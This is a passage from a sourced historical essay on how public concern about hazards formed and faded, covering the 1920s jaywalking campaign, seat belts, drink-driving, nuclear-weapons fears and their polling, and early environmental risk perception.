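Traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s (Norton 2007, *Street Rivals*). About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians, and half of those pedestrians were under 16 (99% Invisible, *The Modern Moloch*).

When cars first appeared, most people thought of a street as a public space for anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others, including children at play. They held a driver who went faster than a horse responsible for whatever happened, and juries nearly always sided with the pedestrian. In 1906 the typical state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour. Safety parades included cars decorated as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to children who had died in the street.

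In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. The local car trade paid for a huge campaign against it, and the voters rejected it. Two-thirds of the police chiefs who answered a survey published in 1926 still wanted governors. According to *Fighting Traffic* (Norton, 2008), the industry and the motoring clubs, which called themselves "motordom", learned from the Cincinnati scare that they had to change people's idea of what a street was for. Norton calls this the social reconstruction of the street.

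Motordom's most useful tool was an insult. A *jay* was a country bumpkin, and a *jaywalker* was someone too rustic to know how to walk in a city. Much of the money for spreading the word, and the idea behind it, came from the car's promoters:

- The Chicago Motor Club bought newspaper space to blame the "reckless pedestrian" for almost 90% of the collisions between cars and people.
- The Automobile Club of Southern California painted crossings in Los Angeles and put up signs that prohibited jaywalking, although the word did not appear in the traffic code.
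- The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents and sent back its own statistics on who was at fault. Its spokesman, George Graham, announced that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault before the first forms came in.
- The American Automobile Association led the field in teaching safety in schools by the late 1920s.

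Police departments and local safety councils campaigned alongside the car industry, and Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they had been jaywalking. In a New York parade, a clown played a jaywalker while a slow Model T repeatedly bumped him from behind.

Los Angeles developed the method of discouraging jaywalking that other cities copied. A traffic commission dominated by motoring interests hired a Harvard doctoral student, Miller McClintock, to draft an ordinance, which took effect in January 1925. The automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while every local radio station broadcast talks on the new rules. The police then mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them. E. B. Lefferts of the automobile club said that the ridicule of fellow citizens was "far more effective" than any other means. The offender saw an amused crowd watching, and everyone in the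 crowd could see that the others disapproved too. Seeing this disapproval is how people acquire the normative expectation in Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. Schools also exposed children to the disapproval of their peers. In Detroit in 1925, 1,300 pupils watched a student jury convict a twelve-year-old of jaywalking and sentence him to a week of washing blackboards.

Many people objected. In Kansas City, women hit policemen with their parasols. One Michigan couple collected about 15 warning cards by crossing everywhere except at the crosswalks. Others promoted the term "jay driver," but no organization backed it. Norton counted 119 articles in five big newspapers that used some form of the word *jaywalker* in all the years up to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone. By 1930, he writes, most people agreed that a pedestrian who held up traffic was a jaywalker, though many still crossed wherever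 they thought it was safe.

It is hard to say how much of this the campaign achieved. Fast cars frightened people off the road even without publicity, and Lefferts admitted it was easy to sell the rules to a city as "motor-minded" as Los Angeles. Other historians think Americans simply preferred to drive. Norton's evidence is strong on what the campaigners intended and on the timing, but he doesn't compare their cities with places where cars arrived without such a campaign.

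Still, the new norm served the people who had paid to promote it. Keeping pedestrians out of the road probably saved lives, but speed governors on cars might have saved lives too, by restricting drivers instead. So the fact that most people came to expect a certain way of crossing the street isn't evidence that it was the best available rule.

### Did custom lag behind the car?

While these arguments were going on, the sociologist William Ogburn published a general theory of such conflicts in *Social Change* (1922). He distinguished material culture, such as machines and buildings, from the laws, customs and beliefs by which people adapt to it. He argued that material culture usually changes first and that harm builds until the rest catches up, a delay he called *cultural lag*. His best-known example was factory accidents, which were injuring large numbers of American workers by the late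 nineteenth century, though most states passed laws to compensate them only after 1910. Steamboats also fit the pattern. The first deadly explosion was in 1816, and the first effective law was passed in 1852.

Critics usually object that Ogburn treats technology as moving by itself while society follows. The history of the street supports this objection. An industry spent money to change street customs to suit the car, whereas the petitioners of Cincinnati had proposed adapting the car to existing customs. The campaigners used a version of Ogburn's idea as an argument. In Grand Rapids, the Boy Scouts' cards stated that cutting corners had been fine when horses pulled the traffic, but that "conditions have changed!" Ogburn later accepted that the first change need not be technological. His term is useful for describing a delay, but it doesn't settle who should adjust.

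### Belts and the law

For decades after the 1920s, safety experts mostly urged drivers and pedestrians to be more careful. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader shifted attention to the manufacturers with *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that they knowingly sold cars whose design made crashes more likely and injuries worse. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologized before a Senate subcommittee. The scandal was a focusing event, though it involved no deaths. That September, President Johnson signed a law that gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars, and from 1968 those standards required seat belts.

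National Safety Council figures reproduced by Langlois and colleagues show that deaths per vehicle-mile fell by 39% between 1967 and 1977, compared with 8% in the previous decade. But they also show a fall of more than 40% between the mid-1940s and 1957, before there were any federal standards. Roads and medical care were also improving, and in 1974 the federal government imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour to save oil, so the 1966 law cannot explain the whole decline after 1967.

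A belt also protects only those who wear it. In the early 1980s, after years of advertising, observers found that 11% to 14% of American drivers wore belts. The researcher Leon Robertson and his colleagues had tested such advertising in the early 1970s, in a community whose cable television ran on two separate lines. For nine months they showed messages about belts to the households on one line only. Observers recorded who was wearing a belt and matched cars to homes by license plate. People in the households shown the messages were no more likely to wear belts than people in the other households.

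Laws got more people to wear seat belts. New York began to enforce the first state belt law in the winter of 1984–85, and by 1990, when most states had one, about half of American drivers wore belts. In Britain, where the government had run belt campaigns throughout the 1970s, use jumped from about 40% to more than 90% when the law changed in 1983. Well-advertised enforcement raised use further in Elmira, New York, where the state law was already in force. A few weeks of police checks in 1985 raised use from about half of drivers to about three-quarters, though some of the gain then faded. Because the checks and the advertising ran together, their separate effects can't be determined from the Elmira results.

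### The sober friend

Wearing a seat belt mainly protects the wearer, so in Bicchieri's terms it is closer to a habit than to a social norm. Avoiding drink-driving fits her definition of a social norm better, because drink-driving is convenient for the driver but also puts other people at risk.

Britain introduced roadside breath tests in October 1967. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross and his colleagues compared casualties at different times of the week. Deaths and serious injuries at first fell by about two-thirds on weekend nights, when people drove home from pubs, but barely changed during commuting hours. That contrast is good evidence that the law caused the drop. The effect wore off within a few years, and Ross thought this was because drivers had learned how seldom the police tested anyone. Fear of being caught had kept them sober, and the norm against drunk driving was not yet strong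 enough to do so without it.

In the United States, Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her daughter. Newspapers had reported such deaths as accidents. The group made them grounds for blame, and states responded with tougher penalties and a higher drinking age. In late 1988 Jay Winsten of the Harvard School of Public Health added a rule that friends could follow together. Before going out, they would choose one person to stay sober and drive the others home. He persuaded television writers to put the *designated driver* into their scripts, and characters in *Cheers* and *L.A. Law* were soon using the term. Chwe's work on broadcasts suggests why this might succeed where advertisements had failed. Viewers of a hit show know that their friends watch it too, so someone who offers to stay sober can expect the others to understand.

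In polls, the share of adults who said that they and their friends usually chose a designated driver rose from roughly six in ten before the launch to seven in ten after it. People may have been giving the answer they now knew was expected, and because the campaign was national, there was no region without it for comparison. The share of traffic deaths that involved alcohol had also been falling since the early 1980s, under the new laws. Public-health reviewers later examined studies of local designated-driver programs and found too little evidence to say whether the programs prevented crashes. One worry was that passengers might drink more when someone else was driving.

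## Nuclear weapons, 1945–1990

The scientists who had built the atomic bomb wanted ordinary citizens to worry about a weapon that most of them would never see, and to press their governments to control it. This was harder than choosing a sober driver, a small act that friends can see one another do. For the next 45 years, physicists, doctors, clergy and film-makers tried to alarm the public about nuclear war. Pollsters measured the response almost from the start, so surveys can show who had heard of the danger, who feared it and who ranked it first among their concerns.

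### The scientists go to the public, 1945–1947

American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which had built the bombs, soon founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. They lobbied politicians and tried to educate the public, as Meyer recounts in *How to Save the World*. In November the Nobel laureate Harold Urey published an urgent public appeal in *Science*. The next year Albert Einstein told the *New York Times Magazine*, "To the village square we must carry the facts of atomic energy." Meyer suspects that such appeals are partly tactical, because people who are losing an argument inside government gain by bringing in outsiders. The scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, and private advice to officials had not achieved it.

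Early polls found that few Americans named the atomic bomb as the country's most important problem, but most saw it as a serious danger when asked about it directly. In a poll released about ten weeks after Hiroshima, Gallup asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country in the next year (Jackson, 1946, *The Quarter's Polls*). Jobs came first with 42%, followed by strikes with 32%. Only 2% named control of the atomic bomb, the same share as food shortages. In a December poll, 59% saw a very real danger that someone would use the bomb against the United States within 25 years. And 83% saw a very real danger that atomic bombs would kill most of the city people on earth if there was another world war. Wording explains some of the gap, since the first question covered only the next year and the question about an attack covered 25 years.

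Eberhart (1947) reported on national surveys from June and August 1946, before and after the US Navy tested two atomic bombs on anchored warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Most of her evidence came from intensive interviews, in which people explained their answers. By August, 98% had heard of the bomb. A third could not say even roughly what the United Nations was for, although the proposals of the time would have given it control of the bomb.

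The scientists mainly wanted to teach the public that other countries would soon have the bomb and that there was no defense against it. The public largely accepted the first lesson. At least a quarter of people wouldn't guess how long other countries would need, but only about 7% said ten years, "a long time" or never. The second lesson was less widely accepted. A quarter of people agreed that there was no defense, but well over a third believed that Americans would develop one before anybody else had the bomb. They argued that scientists who could invent the bomb could also invent a defense against it, so the scientists' prestige undermined their message.

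Half of the people interviewed said they were not at all worried, many others were worried very little, and a quarter admitted to being worried. Ignorance explains little of this. Only one in seven of the unworried said that the bomb posed no threat, and as a group they were only slightly more optimistic than the worried about foreign bombs and American defenses. Most gave other reasons:

- The worrying was somebody else's job. One person knew the bomb could wipe out cities, "but I let the government worry about it."
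- It would change nothing. Another compared the bomb to earthquakes, and asked what good it would do to go to bed every night worrying about one.
- Daily life came first. An apple picker who earned a dollar a bushel had everything he needed, and said of the bomb, "Let it come."
- Some felt personally safe, because they were old or lived far from any likely target.
- Some took comfort in the bomb's power. No government would dare to start such a war, they thought, or at least "you wouldn't even know it if one hit."

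Eberhart concluded that most people treated the bomb as they treated any problem outside their daily lives, and warned that repeating the facts would not necessarily make them more concerned. Many of those who expected other countries to have the bomb soon still opposed United Nations control because they wanted America to keep its secret.

The interviewers also asked how worried people thought the rest of the country was. The answers could have been an early test for pluralistic ignorance, but Eberhart's article reports only what people said about themselves. According to Meyer, this first wave of concern lasted just a few years, until fear of the Soviet Union overtook fear of nuclear war.

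### Fallout reaches the milk, 1954–1963

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini that was far more powerful than its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, about 85 miles away. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Boyer (1984) reports in *From Activism to Apathy* that the year's tests spread ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 Americans were reading about strontium-90 in their wheat and milk.

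Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, brought the danger into people's homes by a route that anyone could understand. A test threw radioactive dust high into the air. Winds carried it around the world, rain washed it onto pastures, and cows ate the grass. Because strontium behaves chemically like calcium, it passed into the milk and then into the growing bones and teeth of children who drank it. Strontium-90 takes almost 30 years to lose half its radioactivity. Linus Pauling, Barry Commoner and other scientists warned of leukemia, bone cancer and genetic damage.

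In St. Louis, Commoner and other scientists joined local residents in the Committee for Nuclear Information, which began collecting baby teeth in December 1958. Parents mailed in a tooth with details of the child's birth and early diet, and the child received a badge that read "I gave my tooth to science." The committee eventually gathered about 300,000 teeth. Its first results, in 1961, showed that children born after the big hydrogen bomb tests began had more strontium-90 in their teeth than children born earlier. The amounts were small, and scientists disagreed about how much harm they did. But the survey gave families something to do about a worldwide danger, and the badges showed other families that they had taken part.

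The excuses for not worrying that Eberhart had heard in 1946 applied poorly to fallout. Fallout did not depend on a war that might never come, and it contaminated milk drunk by people who lived far from any target. Parents could hardly leave the worrying to the government when the government was setting off the bombs. Deaths on nearby streets had taught people to change their habits around motor cars, but nobody could see strontium-90 or point to a particular child it had killed, so parents depended on scientists to tell them it was there.

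The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) turned the worry into a campaign in 1957. One of its newspaper ads showed Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known baby doctor, frowning at a little girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." In May 1960, SANE filled Madison Square Garden in New York with thousands of supporters, and 5,000 people then marched to the United Nations. But SANE worked mostly through famous people and friendly politicians, and one of its leaders later admitted that it had not wanted help from "the youthful polloi." Other people organized without SANE, including Women Strike for Peace, which was founded in 1961 and soon brought out 50,000 women in 60 cities.

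The government added to the alarm. Schoolchildren practiced for air raids, and after President Kennedy called for fallout shelters in 1961 his administration distributed 35 million copies of a civil defense booklet. Officials wanted people frightened enough to prepare but not so frightened that they gave up. In December 1959 the head of civil defense complained to the cabinet about *On the Beach*, a film in which the last survivors of a nuclear war wait in Australia for the radiation to arrive. He thought it "very harmful" because it left audiences hopeless.

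By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the pause in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun the year before. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (2013) estimates that 200,000 people in 13 countries joined the Easter marches against nuclear weapons in 1962. In polls from early 1963, supporters of abolishing nuclear weapons outnumbered opponents by 9 to 1 in Britain and by 96 to 1 in Italy. That summer the three powers signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the US Senate approved it in September. The treaty stopped most new fallout, although France and China did not sign and later tested bombs above ground.

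### Why the alarm faded, 1963–1980

The American movement collapsed within months. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. Boyer reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1965. He cites a different book for each figure, so the pollsters may have asked different questions, and experiments by Yeager and his co-authors show that wording can greatly affect the answers. The decline in articles and activists makes it very likely that concern fell, though perhaps by less than 48 points.

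The weapons remained. Boyer notes that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, although this comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because the earlier period included almost three years without tests. Engineers also learned to fit up to 16 separately targeted warheads on one missile.

Boyer considers two popular explanations for the silence and finds both insufficient. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, argued that people protect themselves from an unbearable threat by deadening their feelings about it. He called this *psychic numbing*. Others blamed the Pentagon and its contractors for lulling the public. But the threat and the contractors were there both in 1960, when people marched, and in 1970, when they didn't, so neither can explain the change.

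Boyer then offers five explanations of his own. One is that people thought the risk had fallen. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had ended peacefully, and treaties followed on testing, the spread of nuclear weapons and, in 1972, missiles. Critics called these agreements cosmetic because they hardly reduced the arsenals. But Boyer accepts that the public was partly right about the risk, because fear depends on how likely governments are to use their weapons as well as on how many they have.

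The danger also became harder to picture. Tests moved underground, which left television little to film. Memories of Hiroshima dimmed, and strategists spoke in acronyms or gave missiles names like Minuteman and Hound Dog. Novels and movies about the bomb grew scarce, so people had fewer reminders of it and editors had less reason to run stories.

His third explanation is that hopes for civil nuclear power crowded out fears of the bomb. Officials encouraged this. In a 1967 speech titled "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?", Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, answered no without mentioning weapons.

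Nuclear strategy became the work of a small circle of experts at research institutes, and most of the public could not follow it. It also became reassuring. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained that the weapons were meant to make any Soviet attack suicidal. If this theory of deterrence was right, the missiles would never be launched, and nobody needed to protest against them.

Finally, the Vietnam War drew activists away from disarmament. When Gallup asked Americans in 1969 to name the nation's two or three most important problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned nuclear war. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament was item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. Young radicals of the New Left also despised SANE, which had expelled communists in 1960 after a senator accused it of harboring them. When radicals organized in poor neighborhoods,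 they found that residents cared more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

Timing helps to separate these explanations. Concern was already falling in late 1963 and early 1964. American escalation in Vietnam came in February 1965, the boom in nuclear power in the mid-1960s, and McNamara's speech in 1967. All three came too late to have started the decline, although one student group in Wisconsin dropped disarmament for Vietnam as early as the fall of 1963. That leaves the lower risk of war and the end of visible fallout, which both date from 1963. Vietnam helps to explain why concern then stayed so low, but not why the nuclear issue failed to revive when the war ended in 1975.

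When public concern revived around 1980, tests were still underground and the weapons were as abstract as before, but relations with the Soviet Union had broken down. This makes the perceived risk of war the best supported of Boyer's explanations. The peaceful atom is the least supported, since the evidence for it consists mostly of speeches and magazine articles by its promoters.

Outside the United States, however, the marches kept growing for a while after the treaty and reached half a million people in 20 countries in 1964. Quarrels inside the American movement may therefore have sped up its collapse. Meyer argues that movements shrink when governments appear to be managing a problem, even if they have not solved it. He rejects the idea, associated with Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle, that the public simply tires of the problem.

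### The freeze, 1980–1983

In 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and a new arms control treaty died in the Senate. The following April the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg published a four-page proposal that the two powers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* follows the campaign for this proposal, known as the *nuclear freeze*. The proposal's great advantage was that people who knew nothing about warheads could understand it and vote on it. In November 1980 the activist Randall Kehler got a version onto the ballot in three districts of western Massachusetts. It passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan for president on the same day.

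Reagan's administration then began a large arms build-up, and some of its members talked of fighting and winning a nuclear war. Publishers brought out more than 100 books on nuclear fear between 1980 and 1982. In April 1982, organizers in 650 communities held a week of talks, films and vigils about what a nuclear war would do. On June 12, nearly a million people gathered in New York's Central Park for the largest protest in American history up to then. Catholic bishops debated a pastoral letter against the arms race. The evangelist Billy Graham spoke for a nuclear freeze, while the preacher Jerry Falwell campaigned against it. That fall, more than a third of the national electorate could vote on the freeze, which won in eight of nine states.

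Support for a nuclear freeze was more widespread than knowledge of the campaign for one. In a *Newsweek* poll of March 1982, 60% favored a freeze, but 43% had not heard of the freeze campaign. Support could also shrink during a contested campaign. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reports 77% national support for a mutual freeze, but in California, after both sides advertised on television, the freeze won by only 52% to 48%.

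Fiske, a psychologist, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that most people did nothing about nuclear war. They didn't write letters, sign petitions or give money. People in Pittsburgh on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and most Americans expected to die if one came. Fiske compared them to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying, admits to fear when asked, and carries on as usual.

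Fiske also found that beliefs about nuclear war had changed little since 1945. This is compatible with Boyer's account of cycles because the two measured different things. Boyer counted marches, articles and poll answers about the most urgent problem, which rise and fall with the news. Fiske looked mainly at what people believed would happen in a war. Those beliefs had been bleak all along, though people had grown more pessimistic about surviving.

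Activists held only slightly stronger views than everybody else, but they thought about the subject more often and believed that citizens could prevent a war. They also reported support from family, friends and others who mattered to them. That support is the closest evidence in these studies for the fifth test, whether people expect others to take a danger seriously and act on it, and it suggests that protest was a norm in some circles. Researchers had little evidence on what the inactive majority thought their neighbors expected, so they couldn't tell whether these people stayed home because they were indifferent or because they thought everyone else would stay home.

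### Nuclear winter and "The Day After"

At the end of October 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to freeze crops across much of the world. He and four colleagues had calculated this effect, which they called *nuclear winter*. If they were right, a country that launched a successful attack might starve even if nobody fired back. The technical paper did not appear in *Science* until late December, and Powell, in a master's thesis, criticizes the team for putting publicity ahead of normal scientific review. Other scientists soon calculated a milder cooling, and the argument over its size continued for years.

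The theory of nuclear winter can't have caused the freeze movement, which had already held its biggest rally and most of its votes in 1982. The theory's separate effect on opinion is hard to estimate because on November 20, 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Lawrence, Kansas, to between 80 million and 100 million viewers. The film had been in the news for weeks beforehand (Overpeck 2012), so researchers had time to prepare to study its effect.

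Studies of *The Day After* used two main designs. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) used telephone surveys of random national samples before and after the broadcast on the same evening. Hardly anything else could have changed people's minds in those few hours, but such a survey misses effects that take days to appear and any change that the advance publicity had already caused. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterward, so it could also compare viewers with people who had not watched. If only the viewers changed, the film was probably the cause, whereas a change in both groups would more likely come from the publicity and conversation around it. But people chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more easily influenced.

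Fiske's review brought together the findings of these and many other studies.

| What researchers measured | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| Thinking about nuclear war | More of it for several weeks, among viewers and non-viewers alike |
| Expectations of the aftermath | Gloomier about shelters, food, medical care and survival |
| Emotions | Somewhat more worry and hopelessness, though not in every study |
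| Views on arms control and defense spending | No measurable change |
| Belief that one's own political action could help | No measurable change |
| Action | More requests for information from antinuclear groups, but no flood of mail or calls to Congress or the White House |

The film therefore mainly raised the issue's salience, and only briefly. Because non-viewers changed too, much of this effect probably came from the publicity. The finding that policy views didn't change is convincing, since teams using different questions and samples all reached it, over periods from minutes to months. But it doesn't show that viewers were indifferent. Three-quarters of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, which left little room for a rise, and the film recommended no policy and gave its audience nothing to do. The designated-driver campaign later in the decade also used popular television,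 but it showed characters doing something that viewers could copy the same weekend.

The television producer David Craig makes a bolder claim in his book, discussed in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), where he argues that the film helped end the Cold War. The surveys don't support the idea that it did so by changing public opinion, though it might have done so by influencing Reagan. He saw the film in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed." But the diary also records his plan for Secretary of State George Shultz to say, in the discussion after the broadcast, that the film showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing."

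### Did public pressure move policy?

Historians and political scientists disagree about whether public alarm changed what governments did. Some credit the protest movements. Others think that governments reached agreements when relations between the powers allowed it, and that public concern merely followed those relations. The two causes are hard to separate because tension affected the protesters as well as the diplomats. In the 1950s, opposition to testing weakened whenever tension with Moscow rose and recovered when it eased.

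The case for public influence is strongest for the test-ban treaty. It followed years of campaigning and stopped the tests that put strontium-90 into milk but left the arms race almost untouched, which is roughly what one would expect if governments were responding to complaints about fallout. But the treaty also exempted underground tests because they were harder to detect from abroad and the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Cuban crisis had also given both leaders a new reason to want an agreement. Public pressure probably made a ban attractive, but its timing and scope depended on diplomacy.

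In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) compared more than 500 opinion surveys with the decisions in four arms control efforts between 1945 and 1980. He concluded that public support below 50% rarely influenced decision-makers, that support of 60–69% could overcome powerful bureaucratic opposition, and that support of 70–79% "causes" the political system to act. He found no evidence that opinions spread from elites to the public. Most people formed their views from events as the media reported them.

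The freeze is a difficult case for Graham's scale, which implies that a proposal with 77% support should succeed. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but it was non-binding and let the two governments decide when and how to freeze. A week later Congress authorized money for the new MX missile, and that fall the Senate rejected the freeze. This may not count against the scale, since a mutual freeze also needed Soviet agreement. Perhaps more important, people who supported the freeze when asked seldom based their vote on it. Reagan opposed it and won re-election easily in 1984.

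Maar argues that the movement succeeded in another way. White House papers show that officials took it seriously. In April 1982 the national security adviser called the freeze perhaps the administration's most important national security challenge, and another aide recommended adopting the movement's language in order to co-opt it. In March 1983 Reagan announced research into a missile shield, which some of his allies had promoted as an answer to the freeze. By 1984 he had dropped talk of an "evil empire" and was speaking of compromise. These memos are good evidence that the movement changed what the administration said, but weaker evidence of its effect on weapons, because the officials who wrote them were mostly planning how to defeat it. Other historians think Reagan already hated nuclear weapons and needed no pressure from protesters.

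The order of events supports both sides in part. Reagan softened his language more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in March 1985, so Gorbachev cannot have been the reason. But the two countries did not agree to destroy any nuclear missiles until December 1987, when they gave up all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. By then the mass protests had ended and the freeze campaign had merged with SANE. Meyer believes the protests still mattered because they had pushed Reagan back toward arms control, which gave Gorbachev room for his reforms. That is plausible, but even without the protests, Gorbachev would have had a failing economy and a costly arms race to escape.

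## Pesticides, nuclear power and gene splicing, 1962–1988

In June 1962, while governments were negotiating the test-ban treaty, the *New Yorker* began to serialize Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Carson, a biologist, described what DDT and other new pesticides, invisible poisons like fallout, were doing to birds, fish and perhaps people. Over the next 25 years, disputes about pesticides, reactors and genetic engineering led psychologists to study a new subject, *risk perception*. They wanted to know why ordinary people feared some technologies far more than specialists did, and others far less.

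### "Silent Spring" and Earth Day

Carson traced the dead birds on people's lawns to DDT, which towns sprayed on their elms. Earthworms ate the fallen leaves, and robins ate the worms. DDT breaks down slowly and collects in fat, so it grew more concentrated at each step. Without this explanation, people could have seen the deaths as nobody's fault, as they usually see droughts and blizzards. Carson also compared pesticides to strontium-90, which her readers already feared.

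The Book-of-the-Month Club selected the book, and the chemical industry's expensive attacks on it brought it more publicity. In April 1963 CBS aired an hour-long program on the dispute, watched by perhaps 10 to 15 million people. A month later President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported Carson.

Yet pollution did not become a leading public issue for several more years. In 1965 Gallup asked Americans which three of ten national problems the government should attend to most. Only 17% chose air and water pollution, which came ninth, just behind highway safety, according to Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*. In late April 1970, 53% chose it, and it came second, three points behind crime. Between the two polls, an oil well fouled the beaches of Santa Barbara and a river caught fire in Cleveland. The second poll also came just after the first Earth Day, when some 20 million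 people attended rallies and classes, so it probably measured concern near its peak.

New environmental organizations, such as the Natural Resources Defense Council, formed around the time of Earth Day (Gallup, 2000). President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency in December 1970, and in 1972 the agency banned most uses of DDT.

### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs doubted that the enthusiasm would last. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to most domestic problems follows a cycle that has less to do with the state of the problem than with rising interest followed by boredom. His *issue-attention cycle* has five stages:

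1. **Pre-problem.** The harm exists, and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events make the public notice. Politicians promise a solution, and people believe that effort alone will bring one without any deep change in society.
3. **Realizing the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and that millions of them benefit from the cause. Drivers produce smog, for example, but they like their cars.
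4. **Gradual decline.** Some people become discouraged, some push away a threatening thought, and others get bored. Meanwhile a newer issue is reaching its second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue enters what Downs calls a "twilight realm", with occasional revivals. The agencies and programs that people created at the peak usually survive, so the problem still gets more attention than it did before its discovery.

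Downs expected this of problems that hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and offer nothing exciting to watch. Pollution did not fit this description well, because dirty air affects almost everyone. He therefore expected environmental concern to decline, but more slowly than concern about most other problems.

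Whether public concern about the environment lasted depends on the question pollsters asked. In Louis Harris polls that let people name the biggest problems in their own words, mentions of pollution fell steeply after 1970. By 1977 most people named the cost of living or unemployment. Bowman (1996), in *Attitudes Toward the Environment Twenty-Five Years After Earth Day*, found that the issue had almost vanished from such answers two decades later. CBS and the *New York Times* asked people ten times between January 1994 and January 1995 to name the country's most important problem, and the environment reached 1% of answers only once.

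Questions that named pollution gave the opposite result. The share of Americans who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in the fall of 1976, even though nearly six in ten thought the country was making progress against pollution. Dunlap and Scarce (1991) reported in *Environmental problems and protection* that support for environmental protection had risen substantially in recent years. According to Gallup, concern reached a high point in 1989, the year of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and had leveled off by 2000.

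So Downs was right about salience but wrong about concern. The polls also give little support to his third stage. In 1977, when the cost of the new laws was already apparent, 68% of Americans said they would rather pay higher prices and taxes than have more pollution, up from 60% in 1975. Such answers are easy to give, however. When General Electric asked about specific sums in 1981, nearly half said they would pay $5 to reduce air pollution, but only 6% said they would pay $500.

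Bowman thinks high concern mostly shows that people dislike pollution. In 1994, 47% of Americans called pollution a very serious threat to people like themselves, compared with 77% for crime and 60% for drunk drivers. A survey after that year's elections asked voters why the environment had not been among their main reasons for choosing a candidate. Only 8% said enough had already been done, while 35% said other issues were more urgent. This is better evidence that other issues competed with the environment than that voters had grown bored with it.

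Concern may also have lasted without attention because institutions survived. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), by B. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood, found that changes in government organization peaked during or just after the height of public concern. Once an agency exists, people can care about clean air and leave the matter to officials. In 1994 a solid majority told pollsters that the federal government was doing its environmental job fully or fairly well.

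Around 1990, majorities of Americans told the Roper polling firm that they returned bottles or sorted newspapers for recycling. Most did not write letters or take public transportation for the environment's sake. Sorting newspapers may have become a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, but Bowman's figures cover only what people said they did, not what they thought their neighbors expected of them.

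### Starr's comparison of risks, 1969

American utilities were ordering dozens of nuclear power stations in the late 1960s, and their engineers needed to know how much safety the public would demand. Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at UCLA, who had headed a company that built reactors, proposed an answer in *Science* in 1969. He assumed that a society arrives by trial and error at an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of each technology. If so, engineers could infer the public's preferences from existing statistics without asking people directly.

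For each activity Starr estimated the risk, in deaths per person per hour of exposure, and the benefit, in dollars that people spent on it or earned from it. For similar benefits, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from things they chose to do, such as skiing or flying a private plane, as from things imposed on them, such as electric power. The accepted risk *R* also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit *B*:

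*R* ∝ *B*³

By Starr's rule, people would tolerate eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Other analysts soon objected that his curves depended heavily on how he had handled rough data.

His assumption was more doubtful than his arithmetic, because people may put up with a danger when they do not know about it or cannot avoid it. By his method, the number of pedestrians killed on American streets in 1930 would have counted as acceptable to pedestrians, although tens of thousands of people in Cincinnati had petitioned for slower cars.

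In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues instead asked people directly whether risks were acceptable. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, judged a list of 30 activities and technologies. Half of the answers were that the item should be safer, about 40% that its risk was acceptable, and 10% that it could be riskier. Fox-Glassman and Weber, who later repeated the study, report these figures in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). The participants did not accept the existing balance, but they were a liberal and environmentally minded group, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the whole country thought.

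### Nuclear power, first or twentieth?

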